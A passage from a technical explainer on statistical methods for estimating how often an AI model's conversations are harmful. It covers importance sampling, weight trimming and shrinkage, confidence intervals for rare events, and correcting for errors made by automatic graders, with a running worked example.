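Sampling in proportion to *r* itself, rather than its square root, gives an estimate no more precise than random sampling does. In the example, it would mean reviewing 61% of personal advice and only 1.2% of coding. Reviewers would find about 253 harmful conversations instead of the 30 in a random sample, yet the standard error would again be 125. When *π* is proportional to *r*, the sum of *r*/*π* is exactly what it would be with equal review rates, because the larger weights on unlikely harm cancel the extra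 precision for likely harm. A developer who judges a sampling scheme by how many harmful cases it finds could therefore adopt one that doesn't improve the estimate.

### When the predictions are wrong

Wrong predictions can make the weighted estimate very imprecise, though they don't bias it. Suppose the classifier gives 100,000 of the coding conversations a one-in-a-million chance of harm, when their true rate is 0.02%, like the rest of coding, so 20 of them are harmful. The square-root rule would review only about one in 447 of the 100,000. Reviewers would find one of the 20 in about 4% of months, and the estimate would then jump by 447. The standard error would be about 130, larger than for a random sample.

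A minimum sampling rate limits this damage. If the developer reviewed at least one in every hundred conversations, the standard error would fall to about 100. If the classifier turned out to be right about those 100,000 conversations, the minimum would raise the standard error only from 88.9 to 89.6.

Another safeguard is to mix the classifier's rates with a uniform rate. If a tenth of the reviews are spread evenly over the traffic, every conversation has a sampling rate of at least 0.43%, and no weight exceeds 233. Every conversation also keeps at least nine tenths of its original rate, so the standard error can rise by no more than about 5%. Li and colleagues use data to choose the size of the mixture. They estimate the size of the model's errors for different kinds of cases, calculate the variance for a range of mixtures, and pick the one with the lowest variance. A stricter version allows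 for the possibility that the error estimates may be wrong and picks the mixture with the lowest worst-case variance. In their tests on a survey taken after the 2020 US election, multiplying powers of the two rates worked better than adding the rates. Multiplying the square roots of the two rates, which gives them equal weight, turns rates proportional to *r* into rates proportional to √*r*.

Another of their tests, estimating the share of news headlines that contain misinformation, resembles harm monitoring. The sampling relied on GPT-4o's stated confidence in its labels. Such confidence is often too high, and sampling directly by it often produced wide intervals because some sampling rates became very small. Across this and two other text-labelling tasks, the mixed method was essentially never worse than either uniform sampling or sampling by confidence alone. However, its guarantee applies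 to large samples, and Li and colleagues warn that a badly chosen allowance for error can make the strict version too close to uniform sampling or too far from it.

Floors matter at every stage of multi-stage sampling. *Confidence Intervals for Rate Estimation with Importance Sampling in Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at the self-driving car company Waymo. One model helps choose which stretches of recorded driving to simulate, and another helps choose which simulated events people should review. The overall sampling rate is the product of the two probabilities. Similarly, if an automatic grader read one conversation in ten and people reviewed one in four of those it flagged, each reviewed conversation would have a weight of 40. Waymo's reviewers see only events that the simulation marked as candidates, so the estimate assumes that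 this step misses no real incidents. Chen and colleagues note that giving the other simulations some chance of review would relax this assumption.

### Pinterest's design

Pinterest's daily measurement of policy-violating content combines these ideas. Dobi and colleagues calculate each item's priority for selection as

views^*ν* × (score^*γ* + *ε*),

where the score comes from a safety model. The exponent *ν* controls how strongly views count, *γ* controls how strongly the score counts, and the small constant *ε* acts as a floor. Pinterest sets both exponents to 1 in production. Counting views in full makes sense because an item with twice the views affects the share of violating views twice as much.

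In the production use described earlier, the score raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. That increase alone doesn't show how much precision improved, as the example of sampling in proportion to *r* shows. Dobi and colleagues examined precision in a simulation with 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violating, and 10,000 draws per sample. Raising *γ* from 0 to 1 increased the share of violating items in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the 95% interval about 46% narrower. At *γ* = 2, the interval was about 15% narrower than at *γ* = 1. At *γ* = 4, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, but a few items with extremely large weights dominated every estimate. The interval was 2.9 times as wide as at *γ* = 1 and about one and a half times as wide as with no score.

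The best exponent depends on how the score relates to the probability of a violation. If the score were equal to that probability, the square-root rule would give *γ* = 0.5. In this simulation, the probability rises much faster than the score, from 0.5% at a score of 0.5 to about 72% at a score of 0.8, so a higher exponent works better. A developer with a different classifier therefore can't assume that Pinterest's setting will work well.

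Dobi and colleagues recommend a short pilot instead. A team first decides how small a change in prevalence it needs to detect and how precise the estimate must be to detect it. It then samples for a few days with *γ* = 0 and *γ* = 1 and compares the number of violations found, the interval widths and Kish's effective sample size, which measures how much unequal weights reduce precision. Finally, it chooses the smallest *γ* that yields enough violations while keeping the effective sample size above its target.

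The team also has to keep checking the scores, because they can become less accurate over time. In the simulation of a deteriorating score described earlier, the estimates stayed unbiased, but the intervals widened because violations fell from 1.9% of the sample to 1.2% and then 0.8%. Kish's measure didn't reveal the problem, since it rose from 43% of the sample size before the deterioration to 49% in the most severe case. Pinterest's dashboards therefore also track the number of violations found.

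### Combining strata with scores

A developer can also combine strata and scores, as in Marsigli and Lopez de Haro's *stratified importance sampling*, described earlier. The strata can be, for example, the classifier's predicted labels or ranges of some feature. Each stratum gets part of the label budget in proportion to its number of cases. Within each stratum, the software draws cases with probability proportional to score^*α*, where the score indicates a likely mistake and *α* controls how strongly the score affects selection.

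They tested it on six datasets where the true labels were known, so they could repeat the sampling hundreds of times and measure each method's error. The table shows relative efficiency, which is the mean squared error of random sampling divided by that of the method. A value of 9 means random sampling would need about nine times as many labels for the same precision.

| Dataset | Classifier's error rate | Labels | Strata only | Scores only | Strata and scores |
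|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Proprietary industrial data | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 18.83% | 200 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.66 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Digits (handwritten, smaller) | 3.78% | 80 | – | 3.44 | 2.20 |

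The largest gains came where errors were rarest, which is encouraging for harm monitoring. But a classifier's own uncertainty can predict its mistakes very well, and a developer may have no equally good score for harm. On Digits with 80 labels, the combined method was less efficient than using scores alone, though still better than random sampling. On Credit default, it was slightly less efficient than random sampling at 300 and 600 labels, with relative efficiencies of 0.93 and 0.87, although both are within about one and a half standard errors of 1. Efficiency also depended on the exponent *α*. On MNIST with 100 labels, raising *α* from 0.25 to 0.5 increased the relative efficiency from 8.97 to 14.36.

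Marsigli and Lopez de Haro also give two theorems on when the combination helps. Both assume that every case has some chance of selection within its stratum, that the weighted results have finite variance, and that the budget is split in proportion to stratum size. In the theorem on strata, they prove that adding scores to a stratified sample helps if the scores reduce the average within-stratum variance, weighted by stratum size. A score that raises the variance in one stratum can therefore be worth using if it lowers the variance enough in others.

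The other theorem says when strata improve on scores alone. For each stratum, let *w* be its share of the cases, *v* the share of draws it would get from scores alone, *e* its error rate and *T* the variance of the weighted results within it. According to the theorem, adding strata does not increase the error if and only if

sum of (*v* − *w*)*T* + variance of *e* across strata ≥ 0,

with the variance calculated using the shares *v*. This condition can fail when *v* and *w* differ. The proof assumes that the weighted results in a stratum average *e*, but they actually average *e* × *w*/*v*.

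Suppose the strata in the running example are the topics, and the score gives every conversation in a topic the same draw probability, set by the square-root rule. With independent draws, adding the strata would raise the standard error from 99 to 127, because splitting the budget in proportion to stratum size undoes the extra reviewing of personal advice. The theorem wrongly predicts that adding strata will help, because the first term is close to zero and the second is positive. A developer whose strata differ this much should use Neyman allocation between strata and scores within them.

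### Changing the rates as labels arrive

An *adaptive* design, which uses the labels collected so far to decide what to review next, can still be unbiased. Suppose the software draws one conversation at a time from the full traffic, with replacement, and updates the selection probabilities after each label. If *p* is the conversation's selection probability on the current draw, then *y*/*p* is an unbiased estimate whatever happened on earlier draws, as in the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator. The average over a fixed number of draws is also unbiased, provided that every conversation always has some chance of selection and the software records *p* before anyone sees the label.

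The estimate is biased if early results decide whether a topic gets more reviews. Suppose the developer reviews 7,500 coding conversations, and reviews another 7,500 only if the first batch contains a harmful one. About 22% of the time, the first batch contains none, and the developer records a harm rate of zero for coding. Otherwise, the developer pools both batches. On average, this procedure estimates about 107 harmful coding conversations when the true number is 120, because a first batch with no harmful conversations determines the estimate by itself, while any other first batch is averaged with a second.

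*Active testing*, which Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2021, is an adaptive method for evaluating models with few labels. A second model, the surrogate, predicts where the tested model is likely to do badly, and the software draws those cases more often. An estimator called LURE then corrects for the changing selection probabilities. The original method required too much computation for large models. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* by building the surrogate from examples placed in a language model's prompt. The surrogate can be smaller than the tested model and needs no updating as labels arrive. They also found that it can choose cases well without first running the tested model on them, and they added a way to estimate the method's error from a single run.

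*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) returns to dividing a budget between strata. It discusses another 2026 method, GAT, which keeps LURE but turns each test question into a true-or-false task so that the model's first word can guide the sampling. The paper argues that this approach is poorly suited to evaluating longer generated answers.

*Active statistical inference*, developed by Zrnic and Candès, uses a model's predictions in the estimate itself. It averages the predictions over all cases, then adds a weighted correction from the cases that people labelled. When harm is rare, even well-calibrated predictions may improve the estimate very little. For a conversation with a 1% chance of harm, predicting 0.01 instead of 0 lowers the expected squared error only from 0.01 to 0.0099. The large gains come from conversations to which the model correctly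 assigns a high chance of harm.

Whether adapting is worthwhile depends on how labels arrive. In Marsigli and Lopez de Haro's tests on MNIST with 100 labels, adaptive importance sampling was more efficient than their fixed design with *α* = 0.25 (relative efficiencies of 10.31 and 8.97), but less efficient than the fixed design with *α* = 0.5 (14.36). A developer who sends reviewers one batch a month can get some of the benefit of adapting by using each month's results to set the next month's sampling rates.

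### Sampling outputs instead of traffic

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling differently, to estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a single fixed prompt. Since such answers can be very rare, the researchers sample from a version of the model altered to be less safe, then weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling to produce matching estimates.

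That probability describes all the answers a model might give to one prompt, whereas the harm rate describes the conversations that actually took place. Calculating the harm rate from such probabilities would require averaging them over the prompts users send, weighted by how often they send each one. A few test prompts cannot replace that average, because Angell and colleagues found that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

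## When is it worth accepting some bias to reduce variance?

As noted earlier, capping very large weights makes an estimate steadier but introduces some bias. Statisticians judge such trade-offs by the *mean squared error*, the average squared distance between the estimate and the true value over repeated samples:

mean squared error = variance + bias².

The formula for mean squared error comes from splitting each error into two parts. The first is the estimate minus its long-run average, and the second is that average minus the truth, which is the bias. Squaring their sum produces a cross term, which averages zero because the first part does. The square root of the mean squared error is in the same units as the estimate, and for an unbiased estimate it equals the standard error.

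Suppose the developer in the running example halves the weight of coding conversations from 40 to 20. The three harmful coding conversations then count as 60 instead of 120, so the estimated total is 640 instead of 700. The table shows the effect for the full sample and for a sample a quarter as large, where every weight is four times as high.

| Reviews | Coding weight | Standard error | Bias | Root mean squared error |
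|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43,000 | 40 | 96 | 0 | 96 |
| 43,000 | 20 (halved) | 76 | −60 | 97 |
| 10,750 | 160 | 198 | 0 | 198 |
| 10,750 | 80 (halved) | 158 | −60 | 169 |

Halving the weight reduces the typical error by about 15% with 10,750 reviews, but does not reduce it with 43,000. The bias is 60 in both cases, but the variance is about four times as large in the smaller sample, so reducing it helps more.

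### Kish's effective sample size

Developers often judge whether their weights are too uneven by *Kish's effective sample size*, named after the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

If harm is unrelated to the weights, every reviewed conversation has the same variance *S*², and the weighted average has variance *S*² × (sum of squared weights) / (sum of weights)². A simple random sample of *n* conversations has variance *S*²/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives Kish's formula.

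In the running example, the weighted estimate is as precise as one from a random sample of about 70,000 conversations, as calculated earlier. Kish's formula understates this precision. The weights add up to 1,000,000 and their squares to 31,360,000, so the formula gives an effective sample size of about 31,900, roughly a quarter less than the 43,000 conversations reviewed. The estimate is more precise than the formula suggests because harmful conversations have much smaller weights than the rest. The average weight is 6.25 among the 112 harmful cases and 23.3 among all reviewed conversations.

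The formula can also overstate precision. If all 700 harmful conversations were in coding, as in the earlier example of malicious code, the same sample would be only as precise as a random sample of about 25,000, but Kish's figure would still be 31,900 because it depends only on the weights.

This matters when a team uses the formula as a target. Dobi and colleagues' planning rule for Pinterest sets the required effective sample size at 1.96² × prevalence / (the interval's half-width)², which is about 75,000 for a prevalence of 0.07% and a half-width of 0.019 percentage points. The running example achieves this half-width, but a developer who compared its Kish effective sample size of 31,900 with 75,000 would conclude that it falls far short, and might trim weights unnecessarily.

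An effective sample size that takes harm into account is easy to calculate. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) gives a version that divides the variance of the outcome by the estimated variance of the weighted average. Its formula uses the unweighted variance in the drawn sample, which gives about 260,000 here, while the weighted variance gives 70,000. The first figure is larger because harm is nearly four times as common in the sample as in the traffic.

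### Trimming the largest weights

*Weight trimming* reduces every weight above a chosen cap to that cap. In the running example with 43,000 reviews, the best cap is about 30, which lowers the root mean squared error from 96 to 90. But finding this cap requires knowing how many coding conversations are harmful. If the true number were 240 instead of 120, halving the weight to 20 would raise the error from 118 to 146.

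Some rules set the cap without using the labels. Vehtari and colleagues describe one by Ionides (2008), which caps each weight at the average weight times the square root of the sample size. In the example, the cap would be 23.3 × 207, or about 4,800, which would leave every weight unchanged. The rule is meant for samples in which a few weights are hundreds of times the average. Its cap rises with the sample size, so the bias disappears in very large samples.

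The direction of the bias depends on the denominator. If the developer divides by the known 1,000,000 conversations, trimming can only lower the estimate, here from 0.070% to 0.064%. The Hájek estimator divides by the sum of the weights, which falls to 700,000 once the coding weight is 20. It gives 640 / 700,000, or 0.091%, which is too high because trimming has reduced the share of the total weight held by coding, the safest topic, from 60% to 43%. If the developer trimmed until all the weights were equal, the Hájek estimate would become the plain average of 0.26%.

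Trimming also makes the estimate look more precise than it is. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015), an earlier version of the 2024 paper, points out that truncating the weights biases the error estimate as well as the estimate itself. With a coding weight of 20 and the known total as denominator, the usual 95% interval runs from about 491 to 789. Over repeated samples, such intervals would contain the true total only about 88% of the time, because their width accounts for the standard error of 76 but not the bias of 60.

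A developer can often avoid large weights by changing the sampling instead of accepting bias. When a few items have extremely high view counts, Dobi and colleagues suggest making the sampling depend less strongly on views. The estimate remains unbiased.

### Merging strata and shrinking their rates

Very small strata can produce large weights too. Suppose 2,000 conversations about a rare programming language form their own stratum, 20 of them are harmful, and reviewers read only two. Each reviewed conversation has a weight of 1,000, and the stratum's contribution to the estimate has a standard error of about 141. If the developer merges this stratum with coding, the weight falls to about 40 and the standard error of the contribution to about 6. The merged estimate undercounts the 20 harmful conversations by about 19, but this bias is much smaller than the standard error without merging.

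In their experiments, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro merged each very small stratum with the one that had the closest median score. Merging large strata can make the estimate worse. If the developer in the running example merged coding with everyday questions, the estimate from the 12 harmful cases among 33,000 reviews would be 349 instead of 300. The variance would also rise, because everyday questions would have a weight of 29 instead of 20. The root mean squared error of the total would be about 115, compared with 96.

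*Shrinkage* is a gentler form of merging. It moves each stratum's estimated rate part of the way towards a common rate:

shrunk rate = *c* × own rate + (1 − *c*) × common rate,

where *c* is between 0 and 1. Let *V* be the variance of the stratum's own estimate and *D* the distance between its true rate and the common rate. The mean squared error is *c*²*V* + (1 − *c*)²*D*², treating the common rate as fixed, and is lowest at *c* = *D*²/(*D*² + *V*). A stratum should therefore move further towards the common rate if its own estimate is noisy or if its true rate is close to the common one.

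Trimming is the special case in which the common rate is zero. Halving the coding weight has the same effect as averaging coding's rate of 0.02% with 0%. Zero seems a strange choice, since a developer usually knows something about the rate in similar topics. The table shows the effect of moving coding's rate a quarter of the way towards different targets.

| Target for the coding rate | Estimated harmful coding conversations | Bias | Root mean squared error |
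|---|---|---|---|
| None (own rate only) | 120 | 0 | 68 |
| 0% (same as a weight of 30) | 90 | −30 | 59 |
| 0.031% (coding and everyday questions together) | 137 | +17 | 54 |
| 0.070% (all traffic) | 195 | +75 | 91 |

Shrinking towards the rate of similar topics works best, and shrinking towards the rate for all traffic is worse than not shrinking at all. The 0.031% target also helps in months when reviewers find no harmful coding conversations, because the estimate is then about 47 instead of zero.

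Using the same *c* for every topic would be a mistake. Moving personal advice a quarter of the way towards 0.070% would lower its estimate from 400 to 307 and raise its root mean squared error from 34 to 97. The formula for the best *c* gives 0.99 for personal advice, because its estimate is precise and its rate is far from the common rate.

### Pareto smoothing

When a classifier score sets the sampling rates, the weights can take thousands of different values, with a few very large ones. *Pareto-smoothed importance sampling*, a four-step procedure from Vehtari and colleagues, replaces the largest weights with values from a smooth curve fitted to them. Trimming would instead cut them all to the same value.

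1. Sort the *n* weights and take the largest ones, a fifth of them or 3√*n*, whichever is smaller. With 43,000 reviews, that is 622.
2. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for the extreme values of a sample, to these weights. Its shape parameter *k* describes how slowly the frequency of very large weights falls off.
3. Replace the largest weights, in order, with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution.
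4. If any new weight is above the largest original weight, reduce it to that value.

In a simulation with exponential distributions, Vehtari and colleagues found that smoothing the weights always gave a lower root mean squared error than using the raw weights. Smoothing also usually did better than Ionides's cap, but the cap was slightly better at intermediate sample sizes in one setting that suited it perfectly. In another setting, smoothing had less bias than the cap but slightly more variance.

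The fitted *k* also helps show when an estimate may be unreliable. When *k* is below 1/2, the weights behave as if their variance were finite, and the usual standard error is reasonable in large samples. When *k* is between 1/2 and 1, the fitted distribution has a mean but infinite variance, and estimates converge more slowly as *k* rises. Vehtari and colleagues recommend a warning when *k* exceeds 0.7, or 1 − 1/log₁₀(*n*) in samples of fewer than about 2,000. For a sample of 100, the limit is 0.5.

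Weights in a finite month of traffic cannot have infinite variance, but a large *k* can still show that a few of them dominate. The diagnostic is of little use in the running example, where the 622 largest weights are all 40 and so have no tail to smooth. Three coding cases still produce half of the variance there. A low *k* indicates that a few large weights don't dominate, but the reviewers may still have found too little harm.

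Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest check this more directly. They repeatedly resample each day's draws and recompute the estimate (the *bootstrap*), which gives more reliable intervals when some weights are very large. They also calculate how much each sampled item influences the result and flag estimates that depend on a few heavily weighted violations.

### Intervals for a few heavily weighted cases

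The usual 95% interval assumes that estimates follow a normal distribution. When harms are rare, it can include impossible negative values, as Kott, Andersson and Nerman (2001) note for small proportions in *Two-Sided Coverage Intervals for Small Proportions Based on Survey Data*. In the running example, the interval for harmful coding conversations is 120 ± 134, or −14 to 254. *Evaluating alternative one sided coverage intervals for a proportion* (2009) says the normal approximation fails because counts move in whole steps and their distribution is skewed. Skewness is especially troublesome for one-sided limits, such as a claim that the harm rate is below some value.

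A single count has a standard confidence interval if the number of harmful cases follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events. Three observed cases are then compatible with an expected number between 0.62 and 8.8, and multiplying by 40 gives a 95% interval of 25 to 351 harmful coding conversations. But no exact interval is known for a sum of counts with different weights.

Fay and Feuer (1997), in *Confidence Intervals for Directly Standardized Rates*, proposed an approximation for cancer statistics. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they adjust a population's disease rate to a standard age distribution, because cases in age groups that are rare in that population may get large weights. Let *E* be the weighted total, *V* the sum of the squared weights of the observed cases, and *w* the largest stratum weight.

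- The lower limit is the 2.5% point of a gamma distribution with mean *E* and variance *V*.
- The upper limit is the 97.5% point of a gamma distribution with mean *E* + *w* and variance *V* + *w*².

The upper limit allows for one more case in the most heavily weighted stratum, even if reviewers found none there. In the running example, *E* is 700, *V* is 10,000 and *w* is 40, so the interval is 518 to 966.

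*Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts* (Graubard and Korn, 1998) adapts the exact binomial interval, which gives reliable limits for a proportion in a simple random sample. The adapted version, usually called the Korn–Graubard interval, first finds the size of a simple random sample that would have the same estimated variance. It then calculates the exact interval as if that sample had produced the estimated rate. In the running example, this is equivalent to finding about 53 harmful cases in 75,000 reviews. The 75,000 is higher than the earlier 70,000 because it ignores the small gain in precision from reviewing a noticeable share of the traffic. In limited simulations, the Korn–Graubard interval contained the true value more reliably than normal, logit and Poisson intervals.

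The table compares the three methods in a typical month and in a month when reviewers find no harmful coding conversations. The true total is 700 in both.

| Method | Three harmful coding cases found | None found |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted estimate | 700 | 580 |
| Normal interval | 511–889 | 447–713 |
| Korn–Graubard interval | 524–916 | 455–729 |
| Gamma interval | 518–966 | 447–792 |

When reviewers find no cases of harm in coding, the Korn–Graubard upper limit falls almost as low as the normal one, because both depend on the estimated variance, which is calculated as if coding were free of harm. The gamma method gives a higher limit because it always allows for one more case with a weight of 40. The designers of a 1999 New Zealand gambling survey also worried about using the Korn–Graubard method, because their weights varied much more than those in Graubard and Korn's simulations. The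 survey, described in *Confidence intervals for proportions estimated from complex sample designs*, estimated that 1.3% of people were problem gamblers and 0.5% were pathological gamblers.

Fay and Feuer give an extreme example, the rate of Down's syndrome among fifth or later children born in Michigan between 1950 and 1964. Few mothers under 20 had a fifth child, so each case among their 327 births would have added 34.63 per 100,000 to the adjusted rate, while a case in any other age group added at most 1.07. None of the 327 babies had the condition. The adjusted rate was 75.5 per 100,000 births, and two competing methods gave upper limits of about 84. The gamma method's limit was much higher, at 188, but a single case among the 327 births would have raised the adjusted rate itself to 110. When Fay and Feuer simulated this situation 10,000 times with a realistic rate for young mothers, the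 competing upper limits were below the true rate in 16% and 20% of the samples instead of the intended 2.5%, while the gamma limit was never below it.

The gamma interval is safe but often too wide. Talih, Anderson and Parker (2022), in *Evaluation of four gamma-based methods for calculating confidence intervals*, compared it with three narrower versions, using simulations and county death records. When data were sparse and the weights uneven, each narrower version sometimes contained the true rate less than 95% of the time. Fay and Feuer's gamma interval never did, although nobody has proved that it always reaches 95%.

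Talih and colleagues also describe a simpler safeguard. At the time, the US National Center for Health Statistics withheld or flagged any death rate based on fewer than 20 deaths. Under that rule, the developer in the example would flag the separate rates for coding, which had three harmful cases, and everyday questions, which had nine. The overall rate would pass because it is based on 112 harmful cases, even though half of its variance comes from the three coding cases.

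For a month with no harmful coding cases, the 95% upper limit given earlier was about 3/15,000. At that rate, the chance of finding none in 15,000 random reviews, (1 − rate)^15,000, is about 5%. Finding none is thus compatible with about 120 harmful coding conversations in the traffic, which is the true number in the example. For rare harms, this upper limit on the number of harmful conversations is about three times the weight, so it would be about 480 in the sample of 10,750 reviews, where the coding weight is 160. All of these intervals treat the reviewed conversations as independent, so they are too narrow if a few users account for much of the harm.

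### Looking at the results more than once

A developer with a live dashboard may check the interval every day and stop reviewing once it looks narrow enough. An ordinary 95% interval is not designed for this. If a developer computes a normal interval after each of ten equal batches, at least one of the ten intervals will miss the true rate about 19% of the time.

A *confidence sequence* solves this problem. It is a series of intervals, one computed after each review, with a probability of at least 95% that every interval contains the true value. *RiLACS* (2021) applies the idea to election audits, in which officials can keep drawing ballots for as long as they like without raising the risk of certifying a wrong result above the chosen limit. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) extends it to unequal sampling rates. In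 that setting, auditors estimate the share of a company's reported money that is misstated, and they stop checking transactions when the interval is narrow enough.

The method works like a series of bets. To test whether the harm rate is some value *m*, a hypothetical gambler starts with one dollar and bets against *m* on every review. The result of a review is 0 if the conversation is harmless and 1 divided by (number of conversations × probability of drawing that conversation) if it is harmful. If *m* is the true rate, these results average *m*, so the game is fair. In a fair game where the gambler cannot go into debt, the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. The 95% interval therefore contains every *m* against which the gambler has not yet reached 20 dollars.

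Suppose the developer wants to rule out a harm rate of 0.1% in the running example. For simplicity, let the software draw conversations one at a time with replacement, with the same emphasis on the three topics. A harmful conversation then has a result of 1.72 in coding, 0.86 in everyday questions and 0.172 in personal advice. The gambler bets that the rate is below 0.1%, and each review multiplies the money by

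1 − 0.3 × (result − 0.001),

where 0.3 is the stake. A harmless conversation adds 0.03%. A harmful personal-advice conversation costs the gambler about 5%, and a harmful coding conversation costs more than half. After 43,000 reviews with the expected 112 harmful cases, the gambler has about 15.50 dollars. The best fixed stake would have produced about 17.50. So the interval still includes 0.1%, whereas the normal interval ended at 0.089%. The extra width is the price of being free to stop at any time.

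Large weights slow this process because the stake must be small enough that no result can push the gambler into debt. Here the stake cannot exceed 0.58, the level at which one harmful coding conversation would take all the gambler's money. Shekhar and colleagues adjust the stake before each draw using the earlier results. They also show how to use a model's predictions, even when their accuracy is unknown. Their method reduces the influence of predictions that turn out to be unrelated to the audited values, and in simulations the savings grew as the predictions improved.

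In the same simulations, sampling transactions in proportion to their value needed far fewer checks than uniform sampling. Part of the gain came from an upper limit: the misstated share cannot exceed what the auditors have found plus everything they have not yet checked. This limit helps when a few large transactions make up most of the money, but it is useless for conversations that all count equally, because 957,000 would still be unread after 43,000 reviews.

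A confidence sequence also assumes a fixed population, such as last month's traffic. If new conversations keep arriving, the harm rate can change while the developer is measuring it.

### Should a published harm rate use trimmed weights?

The first argument against trimming a published figure is that, when the denominator is the known amount of traffic, trimming can only lower the estimated harm rate. It lowers the estimate most where reviewers have looked least. If harm in coding doubled from 120 to 240 conversations, the true total would rise from 700 to 820. With the coding weight halved, the developer's published estimate would rise from 640 to 700, which was the true total before the increase.

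Averaging over many months largely cancels random errors but does not remove bias. Over twelve months like the one in the example, the average of the untrimmed estimates has a standard error of about 28. With the halved weight, the standard error falls to 22 but the bias is still −60, so the root mean squared error is 64. The trim makes almost no difference to the error in a single month but more than doubles the error of the annual figure. A developer who chooses the cap after seeing the labels can also choose one that removes an embarrassing case.

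Defenders of trimming can reply that an untrimmed estimate may be too erratic to be useful. A single case with a weight of 1,000 could more than double the published rate in a month, even if the model has not changed. Readers mostly want to know whether harm is rising or falling, and a constant bias cancels when they compare two months. In the example, halving the coding weight lowers the standard error of the difference between two months from 136 to 107.

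That reply works only if harm in the trimmed stratum stays the same. When it changes, the trimmed figure reflects only part of the change, as in the example of coding harm that doubles. Trimming therefore suits an internal trend chart better than a public claim about how much harm a model does. For the public figure, the developer can publish the untrimmed estimate with a gamma interval, which shows the uncertainty without lowering the estimate. If the developer also publishes a trimmed series, fixing the cap in advance prevents it from choosing a flattering one. When the interval is too wide to be useful, the developer can narrow it by reviewing more conversations in the stratum with the largest weights.

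## How should automatic graders and their errors be handled?

So far, the running example has assumed that every reviewed conversation is labeled correctly. Developers increasingly use language models as graders because human review is slow and expensive. Dobi and colleagues report that a label from a language model costs Pinterest about 95% less than one from a human reviewer. But automatic graders make mistakes, and weighting multiplies their effect. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless coding conversation, the weighted estimate of harmful conversations rises by 40.

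Suppose an automatic grader labels the 43,000 conversations in the monitored sample. It catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The table shows the expected results.

| Topic | Weight | Harmful cases caught | False flags | Estimated harmful in traffic | Truly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 2.7 | 15.0 | 708 | 120 |
| Everyday questions | 20 | 8.1 | 18.0 | 522 | 180 |
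| Personal advice | 4 | 90.0 | 9.9 | 400 | 400 |
| All | | 100.8 | 42.9 | 1,629 | 700 |

The grader's mistakes raise the weighted estimate from 0.070% to 0.163%, but they raise the unweighted average only from 0.26% to 0.33%. False flags make up 30% of all flags in the sample but 61% of the weighted total, because most harmless conversations are in coding, where the weights are largest. The sampling favoured personal advice and so left out most of the potential false flags, which weighting adds back into the estimate.

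The errors also distort comparisons between topics. Coding appears six times as harmful as it is, while the estimate for personal advice is almost exactly right because the 40 missed cases and the 40 false flags cancel out.

### Correcting for known error rates

Medical screening tests have the same problem, and Rogan and Gladen published a correction for it in 1978. Let *h* be the true harm rate and *a* the apparent rate the grader reports. Let *s* be the grader's sensitivity, the share of harmful conversations it catches, and *f* its false-positive rate, the share of harmless conversations it flags.

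1. The grader's flags consist of caught harm and false flags, so *a* = *sh* + *f*(1 − *h*).
2. Collecting the terms with *h* gives *a* = *f* + (*s* − *f*)*h*.
3. Solving for the true rate gives *h* = (*a* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

In the example, this is (0.163% − 0.1%) / (0.9 − 0.001), or 0.070%, which is correct.

The correction is fragile because it subtracts two numbers of similar size. If the developer knows only that the false-positive rate is between 0.08% and 0.12%, the corrected rate could be from about 0.048% to 0.092%. Uncertainty about sensitivity matters much less, since a sensitivity between 85% and 95% would give a corrected rate between 0.066% and 0.074%.

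To narrow the false-positive rate to that range with 95% confidence, people would have to label about 96,000 randomly chosen harmless conversations, more than twice the size of the whole monitored sample. With 10,000 labels, uncertainty about *f* alone would give the corrected total a standard error of about 350 harmful conversations, compared with 96 for the weighted estimate from perfect labels. In about 3% of such validation samples, the estimated false-positive rate would exceed the apparent rate, making the corrected harm rate negative.

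Dobi and colleagues give an approximate formula for the variance of the corrected rate:

[variance of *a* + *h*² × variance of *s* + (1 − *h*)² × variance of *f*] / (*s* − *f*)².

When harm is rare, *h*² is tiny and (1 − *h*)² is almost 1, so the false-positive rate matters most. Pinterest therefore bases its validation budget on the number of harmless items it needs, and tunes its grading prompts to produce few false positives while still catching enough violations.

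A stricter grader can make the correction much more stable. Suppose the developer raises the score needed for a flag, so the grader catches only 70% of harm but wrongly flags just 0.01% of harmless conversations. The apparent rate is then 0.059%. If the developer again knows the false-positive rate to within a fifth of its value, the corrected rate is between 0.067% and 0.073%.

*Semi-Automated Estimation of Weighted Rates for E-commerce Catalog Quality Monitoring*, by Sadinle, Bouyarmane and colleagues, describes two ways to handle the choice of cut-off when measuring how much customer attention at Amazon goes to products with defective information. The first estimates the variance of the corrected rate at many cut-offs and uses the cut-off where the variance is smallest. The second, called median sweep, calculates a corrected rate at each cut-off and takes the median. A trimmed version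 of median sweep ignores cut-offs at which *s* and *f* differ by less than 0.25.

### Validating the grader with a weighted sample

The correction must use the grader's error rates on the traffic, which can differ from its error rates on the monitored sample. Suppose the false-positive rate is 0.05% for coding, 0.10% for everyday questions and 0.85% for personal advice, where the grader has trouble telling blunt advice from dangerous advice. These rates average 0.10% over all harmless traffic, as before.

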